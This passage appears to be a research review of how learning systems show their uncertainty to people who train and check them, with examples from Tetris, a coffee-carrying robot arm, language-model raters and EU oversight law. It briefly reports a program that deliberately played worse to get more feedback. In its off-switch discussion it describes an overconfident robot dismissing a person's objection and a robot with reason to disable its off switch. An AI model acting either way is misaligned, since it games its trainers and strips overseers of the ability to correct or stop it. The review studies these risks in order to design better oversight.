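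The researchers also simulated a distracted trainer by taking the feedback from people who had seen no graph and adding random approval or disapproval to some of the moves those people had not rated. Adding it to 25% of such moves gave about the same average uncertainty and final score as in the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 pieces, a rate of 50% matched the falling uncertainty better, so people may have become more distracted once the program stopped improving.

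This shows that random feedback would be enough to cause the loss, if the loss is real, but not that anyone pressed keys at random. The researchers could choose the rate that fitted best, and people might have given sincere opinions about boards that rarely came up in good play.

In the uncertainty group, people who scored higher on empathy in the questionnaires trained worse players, with a correlation of −0.73. Perhaps they were more eager to relieve the program's apparent confusion. But the researchers tested 24 correlations, and about one in ten such sets would contain one this strong by chance.

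Replacing the crude measure with a proper posterior would not remove the problem. Suppose the coffee operator cares a lot about the laptop but clicks at random to bring the bar down, choosing each route ten times. The software then assigns a 92% probability to the laptop penalty exactly cancelling the time saved, as it did for the operator who really found the routes equally good. The spread of the posterior falls from its maximum of 1 to 0.26, so the bar shows much less uncertainty even though the software has learned the wrong weight.

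More feedback has proved a poor goal in other experiments too. Li and colleagues describe one in which a program deliberately played worse whenever its trainer's feedback became rare. It got more feedback but ended up a weaker player. In another, a simulated robot used its gaze to show what it was unsure about and what it might do next. People then gave less redundant guidance, but the robot learned no better.

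### Finding the feature that the lessons left unclear

The software has to find the uncertain feature before it can name it. In July 2026, Merker and colleagues published a method that measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A feature tends to vary more when the person demonstrating isn't paying attention to it.

Suppose an operator guides the coffee arm across the table five times:

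| Demonstration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person (cm) | 60 | 62 | 58 | 61 | 59 | 2.5 |
| Distance to laptop (cm) | 10 | 35 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 232.5 |

Some features vary more than others however careful the teacher is, so the laptop may not be the neglected feature, even though it looks like it. To find out how much variance is normal, the researchers simulated teachers who cared about different combinations of features. This gave them two expected ranges of variance for each feature, one for when a teacher attends to it and one for when a teacher ignores it.

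The software then compares every possible set of neglected features. Say the laptop variance above is five times as likely from a teacher who ignored the laptop as from one who attended to it, and the variance for the person is six times as likely from a teacher who attended to the person. If all four explanations were equally likely at the start, the probabilities come out like this:

| Features the teacher neglected | Relative likelihood | Probability |
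|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 × 6 = 6 | 14% |
| Laptop only | 5 × 6 = 30 | 71% |
| Person only | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2% |
| Both | 5 × 1 = 5 | 12% |

The software would therefore ask about the laptop. The multiplication assumes that the features vary independently, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't. For example, a path that swings away from the laptop may swing towards the person.

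A high variance still doesn't show whether the operator cares about the feature. Most people don't mind how far the cup passes from the apple, for example, so that distance will vary widely too, and asking about it would waste the operator's time. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, remove the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. Removing them also keeps the calculation manageable, since four features have 16 possible sets and eight have 256. However, the operator may not be typical. If the apple is a glass ornament, the filter could remove the feature they most need to teach.

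The method could also miss a feature that stayed the same for some other reason. If the laptop sat in a far corner during every lesson, the arm's distance from it might hardly vary, and the software could interpret that as careful teaching.

A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more about the features the software had picked. The learned reward improved faster than when the software picked features at random, and came close to the result when the software was told which features had been neglected. There was little to gain when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because a path that did well on the other three features often kept the cup low anyway.

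### Naming the feature before a demonstration

Merker and colleagues then tested the message on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Everyone knew the four goals: hold the mug level, carry it low over the table, and give both the laptop and any people plenty of room. The software started from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person, and each participant added three more.

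Participants taught the arm under three conditions. In the first, they had no guidance. In the second, the arm began by performing the best path according to what it had learned so far. In the third, they heard a sentence such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to laptop" and were asked to focus on that feature. The researchers made sure the sentence always named the right feature.

| | No guidance | Sample run | Feature named |
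|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward recovered | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Tasks in which people said they emphasised the neglected feature | 20 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Tasks in which they emphasised only that feature | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 5 |

To measure the reward recovered, the researchers took the paths that the learned reward function rated highest and scored them by the four goals. A change of 1 would span the whole range from the worst path to the best, so a gain of 0.021 is small. It was still significantly better than the result under either of the other two conditions, where the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

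Showing people a sample run helped no more than telling them nothing. They had to work out from the arm's movement what it had failed to learn, and in nine of the 24 tasks they emphasised only features other than the ones it had missed. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration (2019)* reports a related problem, that replaying situations teachers had already demonstrated was not enough to help them. Feedback helped when it showed how well the learner handled situations they had not demonstrated.

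A difference in how the software learned complicates the comparison in the top row. When the software had named a feature, it treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature and gave the rest of the movement little weight. In the other two conditions it weighted all the features alike, because there were no grounds for assuming what the person was focusing on.

When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. When they removed it from the demonstrations that followed a named feature, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017, about the same as for the other conditions. So most of the benefit came from how the software weighted the demonstrations. The sentence did not by itself lead people to give demonstrations that software without the weighting could learn more from.

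Merker and colleagues argue that this is a real advantage of naming the feature, because the special weighting is justified only when the software has directed the person's attention to it. Their argument is reasonable, but a designer who copied the message without changing the learning method would probably gain little. The experiment had only 12 people, though, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the message alone.

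Naming the laptop did change the demonstrations. People became less consistent about the other features, as one would expect if they were concentrating on the laptop, but they also became less consistent about the laptop. Some took the sentence as a request to show a safe working distance and passed fairly close, while others thought they should keep as far away as possible. These two readings move the learned weight in opposite directions. The message named the topic but did not make clear what kind of demonstration the software needed.

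Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions. The researchers had expected the message to lower it. They suggest it didn't because pushing an arm across a table takes the same physical effort whatever the person is thinking about. A message might save work by reducing the number of demonstrations needed, but everyone in this experiment gave the same number.

Participants had different preferences. Those who preferred the sample run liked having a concrete path to correct, and one said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. Others liked being told exactly what to work on. One person preferred no guidance because knowing what the robot was unsure of meant having to "think a bit more" about how to correct it. A designer could offer both kinds of guidance by naming the laptop and showing the current path past it, but this experiment did not test the combination.

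### Naming the feature before a question

Asking for another demonstration means more work for someone who has already struggled to teach that feature. In a follow-up study, Merker and colleagues instead had people choose between two simulated paths, and used the list of neglected features in two ways.

One use was to correct the software's starting estimate. Ordinary methods carry over everything from the demonstrations, including false conclusions about features the teacher neglected. The corrected version keeps the estimates for well-taught features, discards those for neglected features, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. If the teacher neglected the laptop, for example, the corrected version is uncertain mainly about the laptop, so a program that picks the most informative question will choose two paths that differ in their distance from the laptop. In simulation,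 the correction raised the recovered reward by 13% on average after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with the ordinary method.

The other use was a message that named the uncertain feature and asked people to focus on it when comparing the paths. Twelve people tried all four combinations of starting estimate and message. Each combination included two tasks of ten questions, so each person answered 80 questions.

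Both changes significantly improved the recovered reward. Their separate effects were about equal, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of the two, presumably because the person was looking at the laptop while being asked about it.

The message also reduced workload, as the average NASA-TLX scores show:

| | Ordinary starting estimate | Corrected starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **No message** | 24.7 | 25.1 |
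| **Feature named** | 17.6 | 17.2 |

This is unusual, since most of the displays covered so far left workload unchanged. The message probably made the task smaller by letting people compare two paths on one feature instead of four. They found the questions easier to answer and better understood what each was for. The corrected estimate on its own improved the questions but did not change workload.

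However, participants did not feel the message helped them cover the important parts of the task, and their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Another liked being the one to balance the features.

Those comments point to a risk in the learning method. After naming the laptop, the software treats the operator's answer as depending on the laptop alone. Suppose path A holds the cup level but passes close to the laptop, while path B stays farther from the laptop but tilts the cup. If an operator ignores the instruction and picks A to avoid a spill, the software would mistake the choice for evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. It can reduce this risk by showing two paths that are nearly the same except for their distance from the laptop.

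The researchers also compared these scores with those of the people who had guided the arm by hand after hearing a feature named. Physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference was not significant, and most of it disappeared when they left out physical demand. Choosing between paths is therefore less physically demanding, and there is no sign that it is more mentally demanding, although the two groups were different people.

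Two choices in the experiment's design probably made the message look better than it would in use. First, the researchers supplied the feature it named, so it was always the right one. In simulation, when the software wrongly flagged a feature that the teacher had taught well, it discarded a good estimate and started from a worse one. Second, the researchers gave participants their preferences, telling them to keep away from the laptop, and scored the result by those instructions. The experiment shows that the message can help people convey a known preference more accurately, but people who have to decide how much they mind about the laptop may find the same questions harder.

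### Attending to one feature for too long

The simulations also show that a correct message can become harmful if it stays on the screen. When a single feature was neglected, naming it quickly increased the recovered reward over the first few questions, but the reward then began to fall.

This happens because questions about the laptop alone give no information about how to balance it against everything else. Suppose the operator cares equally about all four features. The software caps the sum of the squared weights at 1, so each true weight is 0.5. The operator is told to focus on the laptop and picks the path with more clearance every time. Those answers fit a laptop weight of 0.8 better than 0.5, because a larger weight makes such consistent choices more likely.

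If the laptop weight rises to 0.8, its square takes up 0.64 of the available total, leaving 0.36 for the squares of the other three weights. If they share it equally, each weight is at most about 0.35. The arm then treats a centimetre of room for the laptop as worth more than two centimetres of room for the person. Although the operator answered every question honestly, the software is further from what the operator wants than it was a few questions earlier.

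Merker and colleagues suggest widening the message as the uncertain feature becomes clearer, but they have not tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people. For the coffee arm, the next question could force a trade-off between a path that passes 10 cm further from the laptop and one that passes 10 cm further from the person. The operator's choice would help set the laptop weight relative to another weight, which none of the earlier questions could do.

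### Questions that show what the system has learned

A system's questions can reveal what it is unsure of even if it never says so, because people draw conclusions from the options. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied how those conclusions go wrong. Their example is a robot that has learned to stack dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. The most informative question might ask a person to choose between a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that doesn't stack them. The robot would learn the right height from the answer, but anyone watching would think it didn't know how to stack dishes.

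A question can also make clear what the robot is unsure of without producing a useful answer. The robot might show two paths that both stack the dishes, one starting low and ending high, the other starting high and ending low. The person can see that only the height is in doubt, but the average height is the same in both paths, so the robot learns nothing from the answer.

Habibian and colleagues choose questions by adding two scores, one for how much the robot is expected to learn from the answer and one for how well the question reflects what it has already learned. The second score assumes that the person watching expects the options to agree on what the robot has learned and to differ on what it hasn't. The likelihood this person assigns to a question is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the squared distance between the pattern in the question and what the robot has actually learned.

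Suppose the robot would always stack perfectly and carry the dishes at an average height of 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. A question whose two options have heights of 0.2 and 0.8 and perfect stacking has the same averages and spreads, so D is 0 and the score is 1. If one of the options also has a stacking error of 1, the average error and its spread both rise from 0 to 0.5. D is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the score falls to 0.61.

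As the robot runs out of things to learn, the first score shrinks towards zero and the choice of question depends mostly on the second. Later questions therefore look more and more like the behaviour the robot would choose by itself.

In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen purely to reveal what the robot knew. They correctly identified the one or two preferences it was unsure about. In a follow-up survey, another 50 people did equally well whether a single question varied both uncertain features or each question varied one. There were only three features, so this may not hold for a longer list.

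The researchers then compared the combined method with one that chose questions only for information, in two in-person experiments with ten people each. In the first, people thought the robot learned their preferences about equally well with either method, but they found the combined method's questions easier to answer and clearer about what the robot still had to learn.

The second experiment tested whether this understanding was useful. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen only to inform the robot, people were unsure whether it had learned anything, even the two preferences it had learned. With the combined method, they correctly identified the cup as what it had failed to learn.

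In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. People never felt confident enough to stop when the questions were purely informative, so they answered all twelve, but they stopped after about six with the combined method.

Halving the number of questions matters more to a busy teacher than a few points on a workload scale. The samples were small, and one person changed their preferences partway through, but the difference was large. The result also shows that teachers need to know what a system has learned as well as what it hasn't, because a list of doubts alone gives them no reason to stop teaching.

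This can also mislead the operator. If the operator cares about their papers but the arm has wrongly learned that they care about the laptop, its questions will consistently avoid the laptop, and the operator may stop teaching without correcting the mistake. Operators need different methods to check a model that seems finished.

For the coffee arm, a good question about the laptop would show two paths that both hold the cup upright and give the person the usual room. This would show the person what the arm is unsure of and also keep the software from misreading the answer.

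### Feeling where the arm is unsure

People also had to look away from the Tetris game to read the graph. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning (2021)* describes the same problem for people guiding a robot arm by hand. When a screen showed the robot's uncertainty, they often paused to check it, and the pauses became part of the demonstration the robot was supposed to copy. The researchers also wrapped the arm in a soft plastic sleeve that inflated where the robot was unsure and deflated where it was confident. With the sleeve, people spent less time teaching, concentrated on the uncertain parts of the movement, and improved the robot's understanding of the task.

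The sleeve, like the Tetris bar, conveyed a single quantity. But its pressure changed as the arm moved, so people could tell which part of the path needed another demonstration. A single quantity can evidently be useful if the teacher can tell from it where more teaching is needed.

Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, extended the idea to show which features were uncertain, using three inflatable rings. People identified the signals correctly 94.5% of the time. They gave better demonstrations when the rings were close together under the hand than when they were spread along the arm, which fits earlier evidence for putting information where the operator is already working. Three features may be close to the practical limit for this method, since people have to remember which ring stands for which feature.

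### Why a bar and a named feature may act differently

No experiment has compared an uncertainty bar with a named feature on the same task, so any explanation for their different results is tentative. One likely reason is that the bar gave people a score to lower but no guidance on how to lower it properly. Approving a move at random lowered the bar as much as a considered judgement did. A message about the laptop has no score to lower, and it suggests a specific action.

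The experiments also differed in how much feedback people could give. The Tetris trainers had a week and could press the keys as often as they liked. In the coffee cup studies, everyone gave three demonstrations or answered ten questions per task, so nobody could have responded to the message by giving a lot of careless answers. If people could keep answering until the word "unsure" disappeared from the screen, they might start treating a named feature as a score too.

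The Tetris program also faced thousands of different boards, and its uncertainty could not be described in a few words. A designer can display "distance to the laptop" only because somebody defined that feature in advance. For a neural network that scores essays or conversations, an uncertainty bar may be much easier to build than a sentence that accurately describes what the network is unsure of, so the Tetris result is more relevant to such systems than the neater results with the arm.

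A designer who shows a bar can make it harder for operators to lower it carelessly. In the Tetris experiment, trainers who had no opinion about a move could only stay silent, which left the bar unchanged. Habibian and colleagues let people answer "I don't know". An "either is fine" button would go further by letting operators reduce the uncertainty honestly, since finding both routes equally good is information about the laptop weight. The software could also occasionally repeat a question and leave the bar where it is if the answers conflict.

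The performance graph suggests showing the operator a different score. Tetris has an obvious one, the number of lines cleared, but there is no such count for a preference. The nearest equivalent for the coffee arm is how often the software correctly predicts the operator's choices. Displaying "Predicted 8 of your last 10 choices" would reward the operator for teaching the arm what they want. Random clicking would lower this score, but it would improve an uncertainty bar.

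When the uncertain feature does have a name, and settling it could change the arm's path, the evidence favours a short message that also makes clear what sort of answer would help:

> Unsure how far to stay from the laptop. Which of these paths gives it enough room?

The two paths should differ in their distance from the laptop and in little else. Asking about "enough room" removes the ambiguity that led some people to demonstrate a safe distance and others the greatest distance they could reach. After three or four consistent answers, the software should stop showing the message and ask the operator to choose between more room for the laptop and more room for the person.

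## Checking what the system has learned

Sensible questions and a short list of doubts can persuade an operator that the coffee arm is ready even if its reward function is wrong, so somebody has to compare what the arm has learned with what the operator wants. The arm then has to accept any correction, and whether it has reason to do so also depends on its uncertainty.

### Why an uncertain machine has reason to accept correction

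A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what a person prefers, but it has only a probability distribution over what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

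Call the plan's value to the person U, and give switching off a value of 0. A robot that acts alone can expect the average of U over its posterior, or 0 if that average is negative. A robot that waits for someone who always judges correctly gets U when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. Waiting is therefore never worse:

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

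On the longer coffee table, the arm plans to take the fast route. If the operator vetoes the plan, the arm takes the slow route, which has a reward of 0.

| Fast route compared with slow route | Chance | Arm goes ahead | Operator can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 better | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 better | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 worse | 53% | −1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The veto is worth 0.53, the same as a perfect answer to a question about the laptop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their argument is another form of the value-of-information rule, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan was good.

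The veto is worth less the more often the operator makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly 10% of the time, regardless of which route is better, it is worth 0.42. At 30% it is worth 0.18, and at 46% it is worth nothing. An operator who approves every plan also adds nothing, however well they know their own preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler's use of it would have little to do with whether the car was driving well. For a robot with a bell-shaped posterior, they derive a formula for the benefit of waiting:

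benefit = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the plan's average value, σ² is its variance, and c is the chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The parameter s measures how steeply the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better for the person. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random.

A display can change s. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that the person knows the plan's value and the robot doesn't. But an operator who sees only "Approve path 14?" may be unable to tell whether the plan is good, even if they know exactly how they feel about coffee near their laptop.

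The benefit also disappears when the robot is overconfident. In the earlier example, the operator disliked having coffee carried over their papers, but the arm's software attributed this to the laptop. After twenty lessons, the software puts the chance that the operator would be better off with the fast route at only about 1 in 50 million. If the operator then objects when the arm carries the cup over the papers, the software's calculation favours treating the objection as a slip. The stop button therefore has to work whatever the software calculates.

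Remedying this by making the arm less certain than the evidence warrants would make it less useful. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Their argument also covers only a single decision, in which the robot can learn only from the person's response. A robot that could learn about the plan another way might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

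### A driving test for reward functions

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a short set of questions that could be given to any robot, much like a driving test. Testing can be much shorter than teaching a robot the right weights, because a test only has to pass or fail the weights the robot already has.

Suppose the coffee operator cares twice as much about distance to the person as about distance to the laptop, with weights of 1 for the laptop and 2 for the person. Each test question offers the arm two paths, and the operator's preference between them puts a condition on the arm's weights, w₁ for the laptop and w₂ for the person.

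| Path the operator prefers, compared with the alternative | Its advantage to the operator | Condition on the arm's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm more room for the laptop, 1 cm less for the person | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3w₁ > w₂ |
| 1 cm less room for the laptop, 1 cm more for the person | −1 + 2 = 1 | w₂ > w₁ |
| 1 cm more room for both | 1 + 2 = 3 | w₁ + w₂ > 0 |

An arm with weights of 1 and 4 fails the first question, and one with weights of 2 and 1 fails the second. The third question is redundant because any arm that passes the first two also passes it, and the software removes such questions. An arm with weights of 1 and 2.5 would pass, so the questions have to cover the trade-offs that matter on the actual table.

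In a small simulated world with a goal, dry land and water, two questions were enough to verify any robot. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other checked that it would rather walk than enter the water.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The robot must always choose what is best under its own reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of features it shares with the person. The tester must also know the person's true weights. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in selected situations, no proof is possible, because the robot might act differently next time. In simulations, such tests sometimes passed robots with the wrong values.

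Brown and colleagues also tried a version for people who can't write down their weights. The person compares pairs of paths for a simulated car, and the software infers a posterior from the answers. It removes questions where the two paths seem almost equally good, since a robot with nearly the right values might get those wrong. It then removes duplicate and redundant questions and gives the rest to the robot.

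When a simulated person answered the questions, the best tests classified every reward function correctly. One of them used only six of the 100 questions answered, and collecting more than 50 answers brought little improvement. When the researchers answered the questions themselves, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set intended to contain about equal numbers of good and bad reward functions. They had labelled a reward function as good if the best path it produced looked reasonable, a procedure they call "unjustified" because it ignores situations that path never reaches. The pilot shows that the method can run on real answers, but it is weak evidence that a reward function that passes is good.

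The variety of the test paths matters as well as their number. In the small grid game described earlier, Muslimani and colleagues found that alignment scores from 12 varied paths correlated highly with scores from 1,200. They warn that paths from only one part of a task can miss errors elsewhere.

### Explanations that the operator can reject

A robot can make the right choices in a test for the wrong reason. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, imagine a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The car might learn to stop for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All three rules fit the driver's behavior, but a car that learned the first might not stop for a dog without a person.

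Their method produces an explanation of the car's reward in a situation from the lessons, showing the reward and how much each feature contributes to it. A tester who sees that "dog" contributes almost nothing can reject the explanation without putting a lone dog in front of the car.

The procedure starts with the most probable reward function in the posterior. The tester approves or rejects that function's explanation in each test situation. After a rejection, the tester can supply the right explanation, or the software can show one from another sampled reward function for the tester to judge which of the two is closer. The software then discards every candidate that conflicts with the feedback, picks the most probable one left, and repeats the test until the tester approves every explanation.

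If the explanations were random, each comparison would remove half of the remaining candidates on average, so seven would remove about 99% of the original candidates. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may not be random. In their simulations, reaching the best accuracy took 64 comparisons with weighted sums and 256 with neural networks.

Tests of the method used five simulated tasks where the lessons left out something important. One set of explanations showed the size and direction of each feature's effect. Another, based on saliency maps, showed only the size. The table gives the average reward that the resulting robots earned in new situations.

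| Task | Lessons only | Size and direction | Size only | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Plan a road route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Adding more lessons of the same sort eventually stopped helping, because they never included the missing situations. Explanations with direction came close to the best possible result in four of the five tasks. But in the dog task, explanations without direction led to much worse results than no explanations, because they identified dogs as important without establishing whether the car should stop for them. The coffee arm's screen would have the same fault if it showed "Laptop: very important" instead of "Stays away from the laptop".

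The paper doesn't report using human testers, and the method assumes that every approval and comparison is correct. People would make mistakes, and few would finish 256 comparisons. A designer could use the basic check without the whole procedure by showing the operator a few familiar paths and explaining why the arm prefers each one.

That check can catch the mistake about the papers even while they are still beside the laptop, because the screen would show the laptop as the reason for the detour. If the operator also rejects every alternative, the software should report that a feature may be missing and stop asking for comparisons.

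### Where to look, and what uncertainty misses

A posterior can help a tester choose what to ask when time is limited. On the short coffee table, candidates with 84% of the probability give the slow route at least as high a score as the fast one. On the longer table, the split is 47% to 53%. A tester with time for one question should ask about the longer table, because either answer will rule out candidates with about half of the probability. For the real arm, the software could run the same comparison over many arrangements of the table and list those where its sampled reward functions are most evenly split on the route.

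A test chosen entirely in this way would miss mistakes to which the system gives high probability, such as the one about the papers. Nearly all the probability is on candidates that favour the slow route wherever the papers are, so the software would never pick an arrangement in which the papers had moved.

The tester therefore has to choose some arrangements without using the posterior. Suppose a confident error would show up in 5% of the arrangements the arm is likely to encounter. A tester who tries 10 arrangements at random has a 40% chance of seeing it. With 20 the chance is 64%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. The tester will usually find the error faster by moving objects that stood in the same place in every lesson.

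There is also a limit on how well any reward function can match a person's answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people's answers when they rate language models often express no genuine preference. Matching such answers wouldn't show that a model had learned what anyone wants.

A tester can look for this problem by repeating some questions later. Suppose an operator gives the same answer 80% of the time. If their slips are independent and equally likely on every question, about 89% of their answers match their settled preferences. A perfect model of those preferences would also match only about 89% of the answers, so a score of 88% would be excellent. If the operator repeats their answers only half the time, the test can't show anything about the model.

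### Making language reward models readable

Operators need to understand an explanation before they can reject it. A neural network that scores essays has no named features like "distance to the laptop", so researchers have tried several ways to supply them.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses human choices into written principles that would explain them. An auditor can read the principles to look for unwanted biases in the choices. But the principles describe the training data, and a network trained on that data may have learned something else.

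Two methods from 2025 examine the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. With *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), an auditor can trace each score back to a small number of these features. *SparseRM* (2025) gives examples of feature labels from a test of truthfulness, including "Negation or disagreement", "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". An auditor who saw the last label, which a single score would not reveal, might well ask why a summary should count as evidence about truth.

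Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) go further in *From Weights to Words* by letting people edit what the model has inferred about them. A language model first looks at many pairs of options and suggests reasons for choosing each option. It groups these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The software then finds the direction in the model's internal description of the options that best matches each name. It learns a person's preferences as weights on those directions.

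After each choice, the person sees what the software would infer from it, in words ranging from "prefer to skip" to "love". In one version they can keep or remove each inference, and in the other they can move it to a different level. The software then fits weights that explain the choices while staying close to the edited inferences. A choice alone doesn't show the reason for it, so someone who chose a film for its director can correct the inference that they love emotional depth.

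Two preregistered experiments tested this, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of choices it had not seen, and people's edits could improve them further. People also preferred the resulting profiles and rated the predictions as more accurate. This is the best evidence so far that operators can usefully correct a learned preference model in words, although the display showed the model's inferences without their uncertainty.

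A profile in words leaves a lot out. The named dimensions covered roughly 14 to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for answers from a language model. Much of the rest may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences. But if people were choosing answers by a quality that none of the named dimensions covers, the profile would not show it.

### Raters who see an AI's judgement

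Many people who check language models now see an AI's opinion as they work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how that opinion affects their judgement. Raters decided whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI that searched the web judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a single human rater. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

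Showing the AI's opinion on those same sentences worked less well. Raters who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences it had misjudged, even though its confidence was low throughout. Seeing its reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. The only display that significantly improved accuracy showed the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning, verdict or confidence.

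In a later round, after practice had made raters from the same pool more accurate on their own, the quotations no longer helped. The fullest display, with the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no display. A display that tests well with newcomers may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar problem across eight sets of questions, with 416 raters. One form of help offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a reason but no confidence figure. Another divided the question into parts, filled in the answers the AI was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Three raters voted on each question.

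| | Right on all questions | Right where the AI alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help (two AI models) | 62.5% | 36.7% and 36.2% |
| Possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Question in parts | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. When the question was split into parts, they were more accurate overall but much less useful as a check on the AI. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, the off-switch argument depends on the right-hand column, because an operator can improve on the machine only by being right when it is wrong.

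Hiding the AI's confidence did not prevent this. When the AI's top answer was wrong but the list also contained the right answer, raters who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% on questions about values.

Routing by confidence also worked less well than in the study with Gemini. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of methods for choosing between the human and AI answers, and the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone. The confidence scores often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a designer can't assume that routing will work on a new task.

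These raters judged questions with known answers. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition the better judges of human preferences, so an operator checking their own preference model starts with an advantage.

### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment or credit decisions and AI that acts as a safety component in certain products. Whether the coffee arm would count depends on its use and the product rules that apply to it, but the article is a reasonable checklist either way. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things.

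| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the coffee arm |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong | See that the arm has no feature for papers |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | See how often the arm has been wrong when it was confident |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know what "84%" refers to |
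| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Choose the other route |
| Interrupt it so that it stops safely | Press a button that halts the arm with the cup level |

The article doesn't require a display of uncertainty, and it sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch. A provider could satisfy it with a different interface, and a confidence figure that people misread would not help.

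These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review (July 2026), in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Planting errors to test a display

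Putting known mistakes into the learned reward is the most direct way to test whether a display helps people catch mistakes. For the coffee arm, a test could compare the short message "Going round the laptop. Not sure you mind" with the dot plot of the whole posterior.

1. Give each operator a written set of preferences, so that everyone agrees on which paths are wrong. In a separate session, let them use their own preferences, which may be harder to judge.
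2. Make several copies of a reward function that fits the written preferences and plant an error in some of them. In some faulty copies, the laptop weight is wrong and the posterior is wide. In others, the arm has mistaken the papers for the laptop and the posterior is narrow. Leave some correct copies with a wide posterior too, so that doubt on the screen doesn't always mean an error.
3. Have operators approve or reject paths under the same conditions as in the workload test described earlier, with a realistic pace, a second job and a varied order of displays.
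4. Along with errors caught, good paths rejected, time and workload, record what operators think is wrong with each path they reject. Someone who blames the cup's height hasn't found an error about the laptop.

Developers of language models could do the same by training a reward model on choices they altered to favour, say, answers ending in a summary. They could then see whether auditors find the planted preference when using each display.

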